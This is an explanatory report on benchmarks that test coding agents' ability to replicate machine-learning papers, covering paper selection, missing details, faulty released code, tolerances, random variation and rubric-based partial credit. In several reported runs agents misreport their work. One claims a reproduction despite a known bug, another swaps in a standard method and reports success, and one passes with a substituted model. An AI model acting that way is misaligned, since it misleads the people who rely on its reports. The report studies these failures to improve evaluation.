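FrontierCS 2 gives credit for any method that does well, as a machine learning competition does, and does not check whether the agent used the paper's idea. An agent that gets a better result with another method may have done something more useful, but it has not tested the paper's claim.

Some agents passed by departing from the paper. One task concerns private information retrieval, which lets a user look up a database entry without revealing to the server which one it was. In the paper's system, each reply carries one correction value for every group of entries, although the user needs only one of these values. Asking for that value alone would reveal the user's previous lookup. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced the values with two checksums, a technique that disk arrays use to recover from two failed disks. According to Faisal,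 this cut the data sent per lookup by 27%. Most agents passed this task, but no other passing run saved nearly as much.

Departing from a paper's design can also have drawbacks that the score doesn't measure. In a task on scheduling network packets, Claude Opus 5.5 moved a set of counters from memory into registers, which are faster but take up more of the chip. Its circuit had the highest score but was the largest of the three that passed, and it cannot handle queues as large as those the original was built for.

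Conversely, an agent can keep the paper's idea and still fail. GPT-6 Astra came closest to passing the SVG-EAR task. It kept the paper's design with two changes: it measured the error of the estimates directly, whereas SVG-EAR predicts it, and it corrected a bias that the paper leaves in. Its code was faster than the original on every clip, and its results were closer on average to those from computing all the attention exactly. It failed because image quality was too low on two clips. We learn more about the paper's idea from this run than we would from a pass with an unrelated method.

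### Ideas that are hard to isolate

Some ideas are a single line of code. One FrontierCS 2 task comes from *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), which replaces a standard layer in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with this function:

γ · tanh(αx) + β

Here x is the layer's input, and α, β and γ are learned during training. A model given the formula can write this code immediately, so a test that removes only the function would show very little. Checking the final accuracy would also show little. The paper's claim is that networks with the new function do at least as well as networks with the old layer, so an agent that forgot to make the replacement could still get a matching accuracy. Someone has to inspect the code to see whether the agent tested the idea.

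Other papers contribute a new dataset or experimental design, such as a comparison showing that an accepted method loses its advantage once every method gets equal tuning. These papers have no new function to remove. LMR-Bench leaves out surveys and benchmark papers partly for this reason, and SciReplicate-Bench also drops papers whose algorithms are too scattered through the code to collect in one function. Scores on both benchmarks therefore apply only to ideas that fit in a function.

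SA-Bench includes papers that compare existing methods. The methods in these papers tend to come with explicit formulas, and agents did well on them. But agents' scores for datasets, baselines and metrics, which are the contribution of a comparison paper, were among the lowest for any kind of paper. Hu and colleagues note that the details of these parts were often spread across appendices.

A model may also have memorised the idea. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) reports twelve runs on four papers. Three of the four date from 2016 and 2017 and introduced methods that programmers have since implemented many times, so success on them could come from memory as easily as from reading. Xiang and colleagues chose papers from 2024 to reduce this risk, and they also reorganised the code, which makes a memorised copy harder to use. Researchers can also test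 for memorisation by withholding the paper, as Kim and colleagues did in AutoExperiment, and seeing whether the model does just as well.

FrontierCS 2 blocks internet access, so agents can't download the papers' original code. They may still remember it, since some of the papers are more than five years old. Remembering the code helps less when the agent has to beat the original, because a perfect copy would only tie, but it could still save the agent hours of work by giving it a good design to improve.

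## Choosing papers and handling missing details, broken software and doubtful results

An agent's score on a replication benchmark depends partly on which papers the makers chose and how many of the papers' problems they fixed in advance. PaperBench chose 20 papers and spent weeks on each one with that paper's authors. RECLAIM had a language model sort a thousand papers and then checked a selection by hand.

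### How PaperBench chose its papers

Starace and colleagues started with all the Spotlight and Oral papers at ICML 2024 and filtered them with GPT-4o. A paper had to contain a substantial experiment that takes real engineering to repeat, which ruled out pure theory, position papers and papers that mainly present a software library. The experiments had to fit on a single machine and could not depend on closed models such as GPT-4 or on new data from human participants. The text also had to give enough detail to rebuild the experiments.

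The team also dropped a paper if at least 75% of its authors had affiliations that made cooperation unlikely because of constraints on working with commercial labs or certain countries. They then picked papers at random from the rest, checked them for problems that GPT-4o had missed, and wrote to 42 authors, of whom 20 agreed to help.

Two research engineers drafted the rubric for each paper, the list of requirements used in grading, and their colleagues reviewed it. One of the paper's authors then checked it under a formal agreement, often over several rounds of questions about what the paper meant. The answers went into the addendum that agents receive with the paper. This process took several weeks and many tens of hours of work per paper, and the team found it hard to train others to write good enough rubrics.

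### How RECLAIM chose its papers

Salunkhe and colleagues wanted a set that they could rebuild every year, so they left most of the reading to a language model:

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 papers with a public preprint | 3,414 |
| Random sample | 1,000 |
| Papers that the language model could fully check | 687 |
| Papers with experiments and no essential artifact missing | 620 |
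| Pool for the human audit | 200 |
| Final benchmark | 100 |

The language model, MiniMax-M2.7, picked out each paper's central claim and target result and searched for released code, data and weights. An artifact counted as available only if the model could reach it with its tools, so anything behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a request for permission counted as missing. MiniMax-M2.7 was also one of the four agents the team later tested, and it came last, so picking the targets evidently gave it no great advantage.

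The team then estimated how much GPU time each target would take. They chose the pool of 200 to have equal numbers from the three tiers and a wide range of GPU times. Within each band of GPU time, they took the papers that needed the least first. They used equal numbers because a sample in the conference's own proportions would have put only about a dozen papers without code in the final hundred.

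In the audit, people opened the evidence behind every decision about whether an artifact was available. They removed papers whose artifacts turned out to be unavailable, and 15 that needed a paid or closed API (a commercial model that the experiment calls over the internet). Confirming that code does not exist is harder than confirming that it does, so they also had GPT-5.5 search the web again for each paper in the Reimplement tier. Finally, they replaced three papers that exceeded a cap of 96 H100-hours.

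### How selection changes the score

Salunkhe and colleagues argue that a benchmark built only from papers with working code cannot measure performance on the rest. In their results, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 of the 100 papers. Leaving out the Reimplement tier would have raised its score to 34% (23 of 67).

The difference is smaller when the tiers are weighted by their size at NeurIPS 2025, where about three quarters of the papers that the language model could check had released code. The agent's weighted rate is about 33% for papers with code and 30% for all three tiers, or 29% if papers with essential artifacts missing count as failures. Leaving out papers without code therefore adds only a few points. It would add more in a field or year in which fewer authors shared their code.

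Keeping only code that someone has managed to run has a larger effect. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) began *ReproBridge* with 742 Spotlight papers from ICML 2026, of which 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. They sampled 50 of the 241 and dropped 14 because of missing artifacts, heavy computing needs or closed models. The remaining 36 papers gave 1,463 results to reproduce, and human researchers matched 1,029 of them.

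The team tested agents only on those 1,029 results, and with the original code the agents reproduced 76.4% of them on average. If the agents had attempted all 1,463 and failed wherever people had not matched the published number, their rate would have been about 54%. Only the lower figure describes how often agents would succeed on papers that nobody has checked.

Limiting how much computing the chosen papers need probably raises scores too. The average RECLAIM grade, out of 10, fell from 4.8 for papers with a budget of 8 H100-hours to 2.5 for those with 96. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect the papers with larger budgets are also more complicated, since they more often require training a model from scratch. PaperBench's single-machine rule also excludes the largest experiments.

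Computing costs also differ between RECLAIM's tiers. None of the Run papers is in the most expensive band, but eight of the 33 Reimplement papers are. Some of the drop in success from Run to Reimplement may therefore come from larger experiments rather than the missing code.

The effects of other filters are harder to estimate. Authors who agreed to help with PaperBench may write clearer papers than those who did not, or be more confident in their results. RECLAIM's language model could not fully check 313 of the 1,000 sampled papers, and those may have the most obscure or disorganised artifacts. Both benchmarks also leave out research on closed commercial models, so their scores provide little information about that part of the field.

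### Replacing papers as they age

Recent papers reduce the risk of contamination, but only until developers train new models on them. RECLAIM's makers can rerun their pipeline on each year's conference papers, since people have to check only those in the audit pool. Renewing PaperBench would mean finding another 20 willing authors and repeating the weeks of work on each paper.

Yearly renewal does not remove the problem. All four agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested were released after the papers were published, and an agent that remembered how to fix a bug in the released code would get full credit. This could exaggerate the difference between papers with and without code, which the benchmark is meant to measure.

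A new set of papers may also be easier or harder than the old one. If authors release more of their trained models next year, or run larger experiments, scores will change even if agents do not improve. To separate a change in difficulty from an improvement in agents, evaluators would have to test the old agents on the new papers too.

### Details missing from the paper

PaperBench's addenda clarify the papers and mark some parts of them as outside the task. The people who attempted PaperBench tasks for comparison got the same addendum as the agents. Where grading needs more information, the team wrote a separate addendum for the judge only.

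These clarifications were necessary even though the team had already filtered out papers with too little detail. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) compares 8,921 rubric requirements from 23 PaperBench papers with what the papers actually specify. Missing hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) made up 26% of the gaps, vague descriptions 22%, and details given only by reference to another source 13%. Information about obtaining datasets was especially poor, and was sufficient for only 5.4% of the requirements that needed it.

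These figures may overstate how much detail a reader needs. The papers' authors helped write the rubrics, so some requirements may concern choices that have little effect on the result.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, tried to get an agent to recover missing details without asking the authors. They call such details tacit knowledge and divide them into three kinds, following the sociologist Harry Collins:

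- **Relational knowledge** is what authors leave out because they expect readers to know earlier work. An agent can look for it in the code of the papers they cite.
- **Somatic knowledge** comes from practical experience, such as recognising from a training log that something is wrong. An agent has to run the code to get it.
- **Collective knowledge** consists of a field's shared habits, such as the usual way to prepare a dataset. An agent can learn it by comparing many implementations.

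They count a missing detail as tacit knowledge only if an agent could work it out from these other sources. This excludes arbitrary choices that a paper's authors never recorded, which no method of this kind could recover.

To replicate a new paper, the PaperRepro system starts with the cited papers that have public code. A language model ranks these papers five times by how useful their code would be, and the system keeps the few with the best and most consistent ranks. It then labels each component of the new paper as one to reuse, adapt or write from scratch, and assembles a first version of the code. For recommendation and time-series papers, over 70% of the code in this version came from earlier work.

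Next, the system runs the code and revises it repeatedly, using the error messages, the logs and how far its results are from the published ones. It also consults a collection of practices that it built beforehand by reproducing 191 other papers. A practice entered the collection only if it recurred in at least half of a group of similar papers and improved results on a separate set of 30.

Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 papers about recommender systems, time series and graph learning, using Claude Opus 4.5. They ran both the generated code and the authors' official code, and measured the gap between their results:

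gap = |official result − generated result| ÷ the larger of the two × 100%

Code that did not run counted as a result of zero, which gives a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.0%, compared with 34.7% for AutoReproduce, the best of the existing systems tested. The gap varied from 3.3% on long-term forecasting to 25.4% on detecting anomalies in time series. The paper gives PaperRepro's advantage over AutoReproduce as 24.68%, which is the difference in percentage points.

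They also removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version of PaperRepro | Gap, recommender systems | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without the analysis of what to reuse or adapt | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without the advice from other papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Without the selection of relevant cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Without running and revising the code | 49.6% | 52.3% |

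Running and revising the code made the most difference, but this is weak evidence that the system recovered what the authors had left out. During this step the agent can see how far it is from the published result, and it stops once the gap is small enough or its attempts run out. It could therefore match the result with settings the authors never used. Removing the step also removes ordinary debugging, and each program that crashes counts as a 100% gap.

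Expert ratings partly address this objection. Three specialists per task judged how faithfully the code followed the paper's method and experimental settings, and how complete it was. PaperRepro averaged 8.5 out of 10 and AutoReproduce 6.2. PaperRepro's code does seem closer to the papers, but the 10% gap probably overstates how well an agent would do if it had to settle the missing details without checking them against the answer.

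Better documentation would not prevent every failure, because code can also depart from details that the paper does state. Hu and colleagues call this "semantic drift", and the low scores on their benchmark, SA-Bench, show that it is common.

### Software that does not install

Some packages had no prebuilt version for RECLAIM's cluster because it uses Arm processors. The agents start without even PyTorch, the library that most of the papers depend on, and must find a compatible version of each package or build it from source. The original instructions usually assume a different kind of processor, so an agent can follow them exactly and still fail.

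MiniMax-M2.7 lost several runs to these problems, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash worked around the same missing packages. For CQ-DINO, a method for detecting objects in images, it built a package from source. When the authors' scoring program ran out of memory, it wrote a version that processed the data in pieces and confirmed on 3,000 images that both gave the same answer. On another paper, it replaced a missing package with its own code, tested this on a single example, and was disqualified for it.

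Installation can also fail without an error message. When Muse Spark 1.2 installed the code for Toto, a forecasting model, the installer replaced the GPU version of PyTorch with a CPU-only version. The agent noticed at the next step because it checked whether the GPU was still available. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash replicated a robotics paper, two incompatible simulator versions corrupted the training data, and the agent discovered this only after training a model on that data.

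The code for these papers could not have been tested on every kind of machine, and the agents did not choose the hardware. Still, the same obstacle stopped only some agents, so a score that includes such failures measures something about the agents. The score also depends on the cluster, and the same agents might do better on more common processors.

### Released code that contradicts the paper

Some released code does not run the experiment that the paper describes. LayerNorm Scaling is a small change to a language model's layers, meant to help the deeper ones learn. Its released code converts the name of the chosen method to lower case and then looks for it in capitals, so it never finds the new method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the mistake by comparing the code with an older copy in the paper's supplement.

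After the repair, the model reached a perplexity of 24.93, against a published 25.76 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Salunkhe and colleagues accept results within 5% when a paper states no tolerance, so this counted as a reproduction. But the agent also trained the ordinary model without the new method, and it reached 25.07, which is also within 5% of the published figure, so it would have been impossible to tell from the perplexity alone whether the method was switched on.

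Muse Spark 1.2 found a similar fault in the code for TAMI, a method for predicting links in networks that change over time. The paper sets a parameter to 0.9, but the released script doesn't pass that value to the program, which uses 0.5 without warning. After the agent corrected this, its average over five runs was 98.90%, compared with the published 98.89%.

Agents do not always act on the faults they find. Qwen3.6-27B found that another paper's script treats the word "False" as true, which made it impossible to switch off a component that the target experiment does not use. It still reported a result obtained with the component on as a successful reproduction.

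When a paper and its code disagree, a benchmark needs a rule about which to follow. Wang and colleagues follow the paper and record the conflict. *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark for finding such conflicts, counts differences in formulas, algorithms and logic. It excludes differences in hyperparameters, because users can normally change those in the code, and details that the paper never gives. This is a sensible way to look for serious errors, but it would exclude a wrong setting like the one in TAMI, even though anyone who runs the released script gets a different experiment from the one in the paper.

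### Results that may be impossible to obtain

An agent can do everything right and still fail to match a published number if that number is wrong or depends on something the authors never released. Benchmark designers therefore need proof that a result is obtainable before they count a mismatch as the agent's failure. CORE-Bench's designers got this proof by running the code themselves.

PaperBench offers less assurance that a paper's results can be reproduced. An author's approval shows that the rubric describes the paper correctly, but not that another team could get the same numbers. The authors' released code has gaps and bugs, so it cannot show this either.

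RECLAIM's audit confirmed that the artifacts exist, but nobody reproduced the results on the same cluster. Salunkhe and colleagues considered doing so but decided against it because of the work involved and because it would be hard to confirm with every paper's authors what they had intended. Their grading rules allow for a badly specified target, but an agent that reproduces a closely related result instead gets only partial credit.

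SemCoT reports accuracy on 300 arithmetic problems, but the released file contains only 200. MiniMax-M2.7 ran the paper's code and got 39%, while the published figure is about 46%. The grader accepted that the agent had followed the authors' procedure and gave it partial credit. Without a human reproduction, no one can tell whether the difference comes from the missing problems, from chance or from the paper itself.

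The task can also be wrong. In the CQ-DINO run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash evaluated the paper's released model and got 46.3% average precision, exactly the published figure. The grader marked the paper as not reproduced because the hidden description of the target required training the model first. Yet CQ-DINO belongs to the Run tier, where agents are supposed to need only the released model. The team's estimate of 0.64 H100-hours also suggests that they expected an evaluation, so the agent probably deserved credit.

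In Wang and colleagues' study, five people tried to reproduce each paper, working on separate servers and without sharing scripts. They could use coding agents but had to inspect what the agents ran. They had to choose the number of runs and the random seeds before looking at any scores, and they could not repeat a valid run just because it missed the published number.

| Outcome of the human attempts | Results | Share |
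|---|---|---|
| Matched the published number | 1,029 | 70.3% |
| Ran, but gave a different number | 183 | 12.5% |
| Failed because of missing artifacts, software dependencies or faulty code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Needed too much computing power or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

All of these papers had released code and passed the earlier checks, yet almost 30% of their results were unsuitable as targets. RECLAIM chose its papers differently, so its share may differ. Still, the finding suggests that the agents were not at fault in some of the 76 RECLAIM runs that carried out the right experiment but missed the tolerance. If several people also missed the number on the same cluster, the likely cause would be the target or the hardware, whereas if they matched it, the likely cause would be the agent.

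A person's failure to reproduce a published result does not prove the result wrong, because someone with more time or the authors' help might still succeed. Choosing papers by whether people could reproduce them may also favor the results that suit coding agents best, because the people in this study worked with such agents.

### Should a benchmark supply the missing details?

One view is that clarifications make the scoring fair, because a rubric may require one reading of an ambiguous sentence, and an agent that chooses another reasonable reading would lose credit. Raff had much more success with papers whose authors answered his questions, which also suggests that some details can't be worked out without help.

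One argument against filling in a paper's missing details is that researchers constantly have to work from incomplete descriptions, so a benchmark that completes them no longer tests part of the skill it should measure. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They had Claude Opus 5 prepare an improved version of each paper's materials, with repaired code, a working software environment, scripts to launch the experiments and a written guide. Four models then tried to reproduce the same results with either the original code or the improved materials.

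The improved materials raised the average success rate from 76.4% to 92.6% and reduced the gap between the best and worst models from 21.6 percentage points to 3.9. Much of the original gap evidently came from differences in how well the models coped with poor materials. Some of the narrowing was inevitable as all four models approached 100%, but a benchmark that corrects such materials would still distinguish poorly between these models.

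This experiment provides more evidence about broken software than about missing details, because success fell most when the team removed the repaired code or the software environment. Xiang and colleagues tested the effect of missing details more directly by giving three models lists of those details. The lists clearly helped only one model, so the value of clarifications may vary a great deal between models.

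The better policy depends on whether an agent could work out the missing detail. A competent researcher can find the usual way to prepare a well-known dataset, but can't deduce which examples the authors set aside for testing. PaperBench's addenda are easiest to justify for details that can't be deduced. *LHAW* (2026), a study of general office-style tasks, offers a way to separate the two kinds of detail. It deliberately removes pieces of information from the instructions and scores each piece for how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it.

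A replication benchmark could have agents attempt each paper with two versions of its addendum. One would contain only the critical details that an agent could not guess, and the other would contain all the details. The score with the full addendum would measure how well an agent carries out an experiment once it knows what to do, and the difference between the two scores would measure how well it fills gaps.

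## Deciding when a result counts as reproduced

An agent that repeats an experiment rarely gets exactly the published number, so a benchmark needs a rule for how close is close enough. Four criteria are in use:

| What has to match | Example |
|---|---|
| A number, within a tolerance | In RECLAIM, SharpZO must reach 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT |
| A direction or ranking | In PaperBench, removing one term from a forecasting method must lower its average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) in every setup |
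| The shape of a curve | In RECLAIM, a learning algorithm's regret, its total loss compared with always choosing best, must grow more slowly than a straight line |
| Support for the same claim | Raff accepted a 300-fold speed-up where the paper reported a 700-fold one |

The same run can pass one criterion and fail another. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash repaired and ran the LayerNorm Scaling code, the resulting perplexity was close enough to the published one. The new method still beat ordinary training, but by only 0.14, compared with 0.97 in the paper. An improvement one seventh as large, from a single training run of each model, is very weak evidence that the method helps. RECLAIM's grader noted the smaller gap but still counted the paper as reproduced, because the target was the published perplexity.

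### The rules in three benchmarks

Salunkhe and colleagues fixed RECLAIM's target results in advance, using the configuration that needs the least compute to support each paper's central claim. The SharpZO target, for example, should take about four minutes on an H100.

For 62 of the 100 papers, the agent has to match a number. For 21 it must beat a stated baseline, and for 14 it must clear a threshold, such as an attack that succeeds more than half the time. Of the other three papers, one requires an improvement of a certain size, one requires a value within a range, and one has no recorded criterion type. If the authors state no tolerance, the 5% default applies, and the grader may not relax it afterwards.

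The 5% tolerance is relative to the published value, so it is generous for high accuracies. A replication of SharpZO passes with any accuracy from 75.4% to 83.4%. If the target is a test accuracy of 97.3%, then 92.5% is close enough, even though a model with that accuracy makes nearly three times as many mistakes. For a target of 6.3%, the margin is only 0.3 points.

A single number can also leave out the comparison that a paper is about. SharpZO claims that its method improves on earlier ones. An agent that gets 79% has shown that the method performs as reported, but it has not run the earlier methods, so the claim still depends on the paper's figures for them.

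PaperBench sets no numerical tolerance and leaves a judge to decide whether an outcome agrees with the paper. Of its 8,316 requirements, 566 (about 7%) are Result Match requirements, which concern the outcome of an experiment. The rest give partial credit for writing and running the code. Starace and colleagues tell agents that their results should follow the paper's general trends, within "a reasonable margin of error". Relying on a judge suits results that no single number captures, but two judges could disagree about what is reasonable. The forecasting requirement in the table also doesn't state how large the drop in F1 must be, so under a literal reading, a tiny drop is enough.

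CORE-Bench takes its tolerance from the code itself, using the 95% prediction interval that Siegel and colleagues calculated from three runs. The usual formula for such an interval, with n runs, is:

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the runs, and t is a multiplier that grows as the number of runs falls. For three runs, t is 4.30, and the interval extends about five standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the runs gave 70.0, 70.8 and 71.6, the grader would accept anything from 66.8 to 74.8. Ten runs with the same spread would narrow the margin from 4 points to 1.9. Three runs can also agree by luck. Results of 70.7, 70.8 and 70.9 would give a margin of only half a point, even if the code normally varies much more.

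These weaknesses have little effect on CORE-Bench scores, because only 17 of its 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. Variation is harder to avoid in RECLAIM and PaperBench, which include many experiments that train a model.

### How chance affects the verdict

Training usually starts from random values and presents the data in random order. A number called the seed determines these choices, and changing it changes the final accuracy. Suppose an experiment's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The published number came from one seed and the agent's number comes from another, so both vary. The standard deviation of the difference between them is:

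√(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13 points

If the results follow a normal distribution, the two numbers will differ by more than 1 point 38% of the time, so a tolerance of 1 point either way would reject 38% of correct attempts.

Widening the tolerance from 1 point to 2.2 points would reject only 5% of correct replications, but it would also pass more incorrect ones. An agent whose error lowers accuracy by 2 points would pass 18% of the time with a 1-point tolerance and 57% of the time with a 2.2-point tolerance.

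Repeated runs reduce both problems, because an average varies less than a single result. With the tolerance kept at 1 point:

| Runs averaged | Correct attempts rejected | Attempts with a 2-point error accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One by the authors, one by the agent | 38% | 18% |
| Five by one side, one by the other | 25% | 13% |
| Five by each | 5% | 2% |

The agent can't solve the problem alone, because the published number may itself be unusually high or low. If that number came from a single run, 21% of correct attempts would fail even if the agent averaged thousands of runs.

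Chance also affects rankings. If one method is truly 1 point better than another, single runs will put them in the wrong order 19% of the time. If a replication had to show the better method winning in each of five setups, with one run of each method per setup, it would fail about two times in three. Averaging five runs of each method in each setup would reduce this to about one time in nine.

Some experiments vary far less than this. When Muse Spark 1.2 reproduced TAMI, its five seeds gave results between 98.88% and 98.92%, so one run would have been enough. A sensible tolerance therefore depends on the experiment, and setting it requires measuring the variation. RECLAIM instead has agents follow the paper, so if the paper averaged over several seeds, the agent should too. A single run with no fixed seed still counts as a reproduction if it falls within the tolerance, but it scores at most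 9 out of 10.

### Why a near miss has no obvious cause

RECLAIM had 76 near misses, which were faithful runs whose results fell outside the tolerance. Most came from the two strongest agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (26) and Muse Spark 1.2 (27), while the weakest, MiniMax-M2.7, had seven. Weaker agents more often failed before they had a valid number to compare.

The 5% tolerance is often too wide for chance to explain the misses. If SharpZO's accuracy varied between seeds by 0.8 points, a correct run would miss its target less than once in a thousand times. Chance is a better explanation where the tolerance is small compared with the variation between seeds, but Salunkhe and colleagues did not measure that variation for each paper.

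MiniMax-M2.7's attempt at SemCoT shows how a shortfall can have several causes at once. The agent fell about 7 points short, using a released file with only 200 of the 300 problems. At an accuracy near 40%, the choice of 200 problems alone gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. The shortfall is about twice that, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The incomplete file was the authors' fault, but the agent could have checked whether it mattered by running the full set for about $4. It considered this second run, which it estimated would take 2.1 GPU-hours, and decided against it with 31 hours left.

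In another of the 76 attempts, the agent was clearly at fault. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was replicating Default MoE, a method for training networks that use only some of their parts for each input. The target required a comparison with ordinary training, but a time limit set by the agent stopped the ordinary run after 205 steps, when the agent had used only 37 of its 96 GPU-hours. A language model assigned the "near miss" label, so the 76 attempts are not all equally faithful replications.

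When an attempt misses the published number, repeating it with new seeds can help identify the cause. If the results scatter around the published number, the miss was probably chance. If they cluster well away from it, something is consistently different, which could be the agent's code, the hardware or the paper. Running the paper's baseline narrows this down. If the baseline matches its published number and the new method doesn't, the data and the measurement are probably fine, and the fault is more likely in the agent's version of the method or in the paper's claim about it. Deciding between those two requires a version of the method known to be correct, from the authors or an independent person.

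### Hard cases

An agent might save time by scaling down an experiment, for example by training a smaller model or testing on part of the data. RECLAIM forbids this because the original paper usually has no published number for the reduced experiment. Instead, its designers keep the task small by choosing a small configuration that the authors reported. The agent may use a different model only when the authors never released the exact one. It may then evaluate the closest model they did release, provided that it uses the same method and is the same size. The experiments in SUPER are much smaller than the originals, but experts solved the same reduced tasks, so the agent's results can be compared fairly with theirs. Without such a number for comparison, a reduced experiment can show that the code runs, and perhaps that one method beats another, but it can't confirm the published value.

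Checking only the final number can pass a run that used the wrong method. Muse Spark 1.2 had to reach 79.01% on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, using a paper's new rule for training compressed networks. Its version of the rule had reached only 12% after two passes through the data, so it switched to a standard training method, got 89.26% and reported success. The grader disqualified the run because it had used essentially the method the paper argues against. The result was also too high to be within 5% of the target, but a score of 79% from the same method would have passed a check of the number alone.

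RECLAIM's grader checks how the agent produced each number, but it can miss a substitution. In one of the 73 successful runs, the language model that labelled outcomes found that the passing number came from a related model instead of the one specified. In PaperBench, the judge for a Result Match requirement sees the outputs and the log but not the source code, so it may accept a number produced by the wrong method. The agent should still lose credit on the separate requirements that cover the code.

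Some papers report the best of several runs. With five seeds and the same standard deviation of 0.8 points, the best result is on average 0.9 points above the mean. An agent that correctly runs the experiment once will fall outside a 1-point tolerance about half the time. If it runs five seeds and takes the best, it will fall outside about one time in five. For this reason, RECLAIM's instructions require the agent to repeat the paper's selection procedure. The opposite mistake is to compare the best of several runs with a published average, which makes a faulty method look better than it is. The people in Wang and colleagues' study prevented this by choosing their seeds before they saw any scores.

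An agent may fail to match a published result because the paper is wrong. Suppose it discovers that some of the paper's test images were also in the training data. It removes them, and accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. This discovery may be more useful than a successful reproduction, but the agent has missed the published number. RECLAIM instructs its grader not to judge whether the paper is true, and a run that measures the right quantity but clearly misses the published number gets at most 6 out of 10, a partial success. In PaperBench, the agent would lose the Result Match credit but could keep the credit for its code. CORE-Bench avoids part of the problem by taking its answers from the code's output, so an agent can pass even when the paper misreports that output. But if the code is faulty, the agent has to report the faulty result to pass.

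Giving full credit to any agent that declares a paper wrong would be worse, because an agent with a bug in its own code would often reach the same conclusion. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers of the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge rechecked every claim that a paper's result was false. A benchmark could include papers with errors that their authors have acknowledged and give credit only to agents that identify the actual error.

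## Rubrics and partial credit

Most attempts at a replication task fail, but by very different amounts. One agent may run nearly every experiment and narrowly miss the published numbers, while another gives up after installing the software. Under pass-or-fail grading, both get the same score. Partial credit requires dividing each paper into parts and deciding how much each part is worth.

### How a PaperBench rubric works

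A PaperBench rubric is a tree of requirements. The top requirement is a statement such as "The core contributions of the paper have been reproduced." The level below might have one requirement for each contribution, and these are divided further until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The requirements at the ends of the branches are called leaf requirements, and the judge passes or fails each one. The 20 papers have 8,316 leaf requirements in total.

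One of the papers introduces functional reward encodings (FRE), a method in reinforcement learning. Its rubric has a branch for implementing the necessary methods. Within that branch, one path leads from the FRE model to the model's encoder and finally to a leaf that requires the code to rescale each reward to between 0 and 1 and sort it into one of 32 bins. Only seven of the rubric's 437 leaves concern the paper's results.

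There are three types of leaf, and the judge sees different files for each:

| Type | What the judge checks | Files the judge sees | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Development | Whether the source code correctly implements something | Documentation, source code and `reproduce.sh` | 3,674 (44%) |
| Execution | Whether running `reproduce.sh` carried out a particular step | The same files, plus the log of the run | 4,076 (49%) |
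| Result Match | Whether the outcome agrees with the paper | Documentation, `reproduce.sh`, the log and the run's output files, but no source code | 566 (7%) |

The forecasting requirement described earlier, that removing one term must lower the F1 score, is a Result Match leaf. A related Execution leaf requires only that the script tested the method without that term in every setup and recorded the scores. An agent can therefore earn credit for running the experiment even if it gives the wrong result.

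Each requirement also has a weight, which people set by hand. It expresses how important the requirement is compared with its siblings (the others directly below the same parent), and has nothing to do with difficulty. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. Repeating this calculation up to the top of the tree gives the paper's replication score. The same score can be written as a sum over the leaves that passed:

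replication score = Σ (w₁/S₁ × w₂/S₂ × … × wₙ/Sₙ)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the requirements on the path from just below the root to the leaf, and each S is the total weight of the corresponding requirement and its siblings. The benchmark score is the plain average of the scores on the 20 papers.

### A worked example

In the invented paper on training image classifiers with wrong labels, the new method reaches 78% accuracy and ordinary training reaches 71%. The paper's rubric could have three main branches: preparing the data (weight 1), implementing the methods (weight 3) and running the main experiment (weight 1).

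| Leaf requirement | Type | Calculation | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the images | Code Development | 1/5 × 1/2 | 10% |
| Corrupt 40% of the labels | Code Development | 1/5 × 1/2 | 10% |
| Implement the new method | Code Development | 3/5 × 2/6 | 20% |
| Implement ordinary training | Code Development | 3/5 × 1/6 | 10% |
| Implement the older methods (six leaves) | Code Development | 3/5 × 3/6 × 1/6 | 5% each |
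| Train with the new method and with ordinary training | Execution | 1/5 × 1/2 | 10% |
| The new method wins by about 7 points | Result Match | 1/5 × 1/2 | 10% |

The older methods are worth 30% together, split across six leaves worth 5% each. If the rubric split the same 30% into 30 leaves, each would be worth 1%. PaperBench's rubrics vary widely in their number of leaves. A paper on neural networks that solve physics equations has 1,963 leaves, worth 0.05% of its score each on average, while a paper on generative models has 69, worth 1.4% each on average. The physics paper has 24% of all the leaves in PaperBench but determines only 5% of the benchmark score.

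Two hypothetical agents attempt the invented paper. Agent A writes correct code for everything, but a wrong file path makes its script crash before any training starts. It scores 80%. Agent B skips the older methods, runs the main experiment and finds the 7-point improvement. It scores 70%, although only Agent B tested the paper's claim.

If the main experiment had a weight of 2 instead of 1, Agent A would score 67% and Agent B 75%. Either weight would be defensible, and Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the papers they used would be equally valid.

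The invented rubric gives code 80% of the weight, more than PaperBench does. In tests in April 2025, GPT-4o averaged 7.7% on Code Development leaves, almost nothing on the other two types, and 4.1% overall. This suggests that code has roughly half of the weight in PaperBench, so an agent with perfect code and no working script would score around 50%.

### The case for and against partial credit

Replicating a paper means matching its results, so Starace and colleagues could have used only Result Match leaves. They added the other types so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. With results alone, the early scores would have been almost useless for comparing agents. In the basic scaffold, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 all averaged 0.0% on Result Match, but their overall scores were 4.1%, 6.0% and 13.2%. o1 scored higher overall than GPT-4o because it did much better on both code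 and execution. The breakdown by type also shows where agents fail, which in these tests was usually between writing the code and getting it to run.

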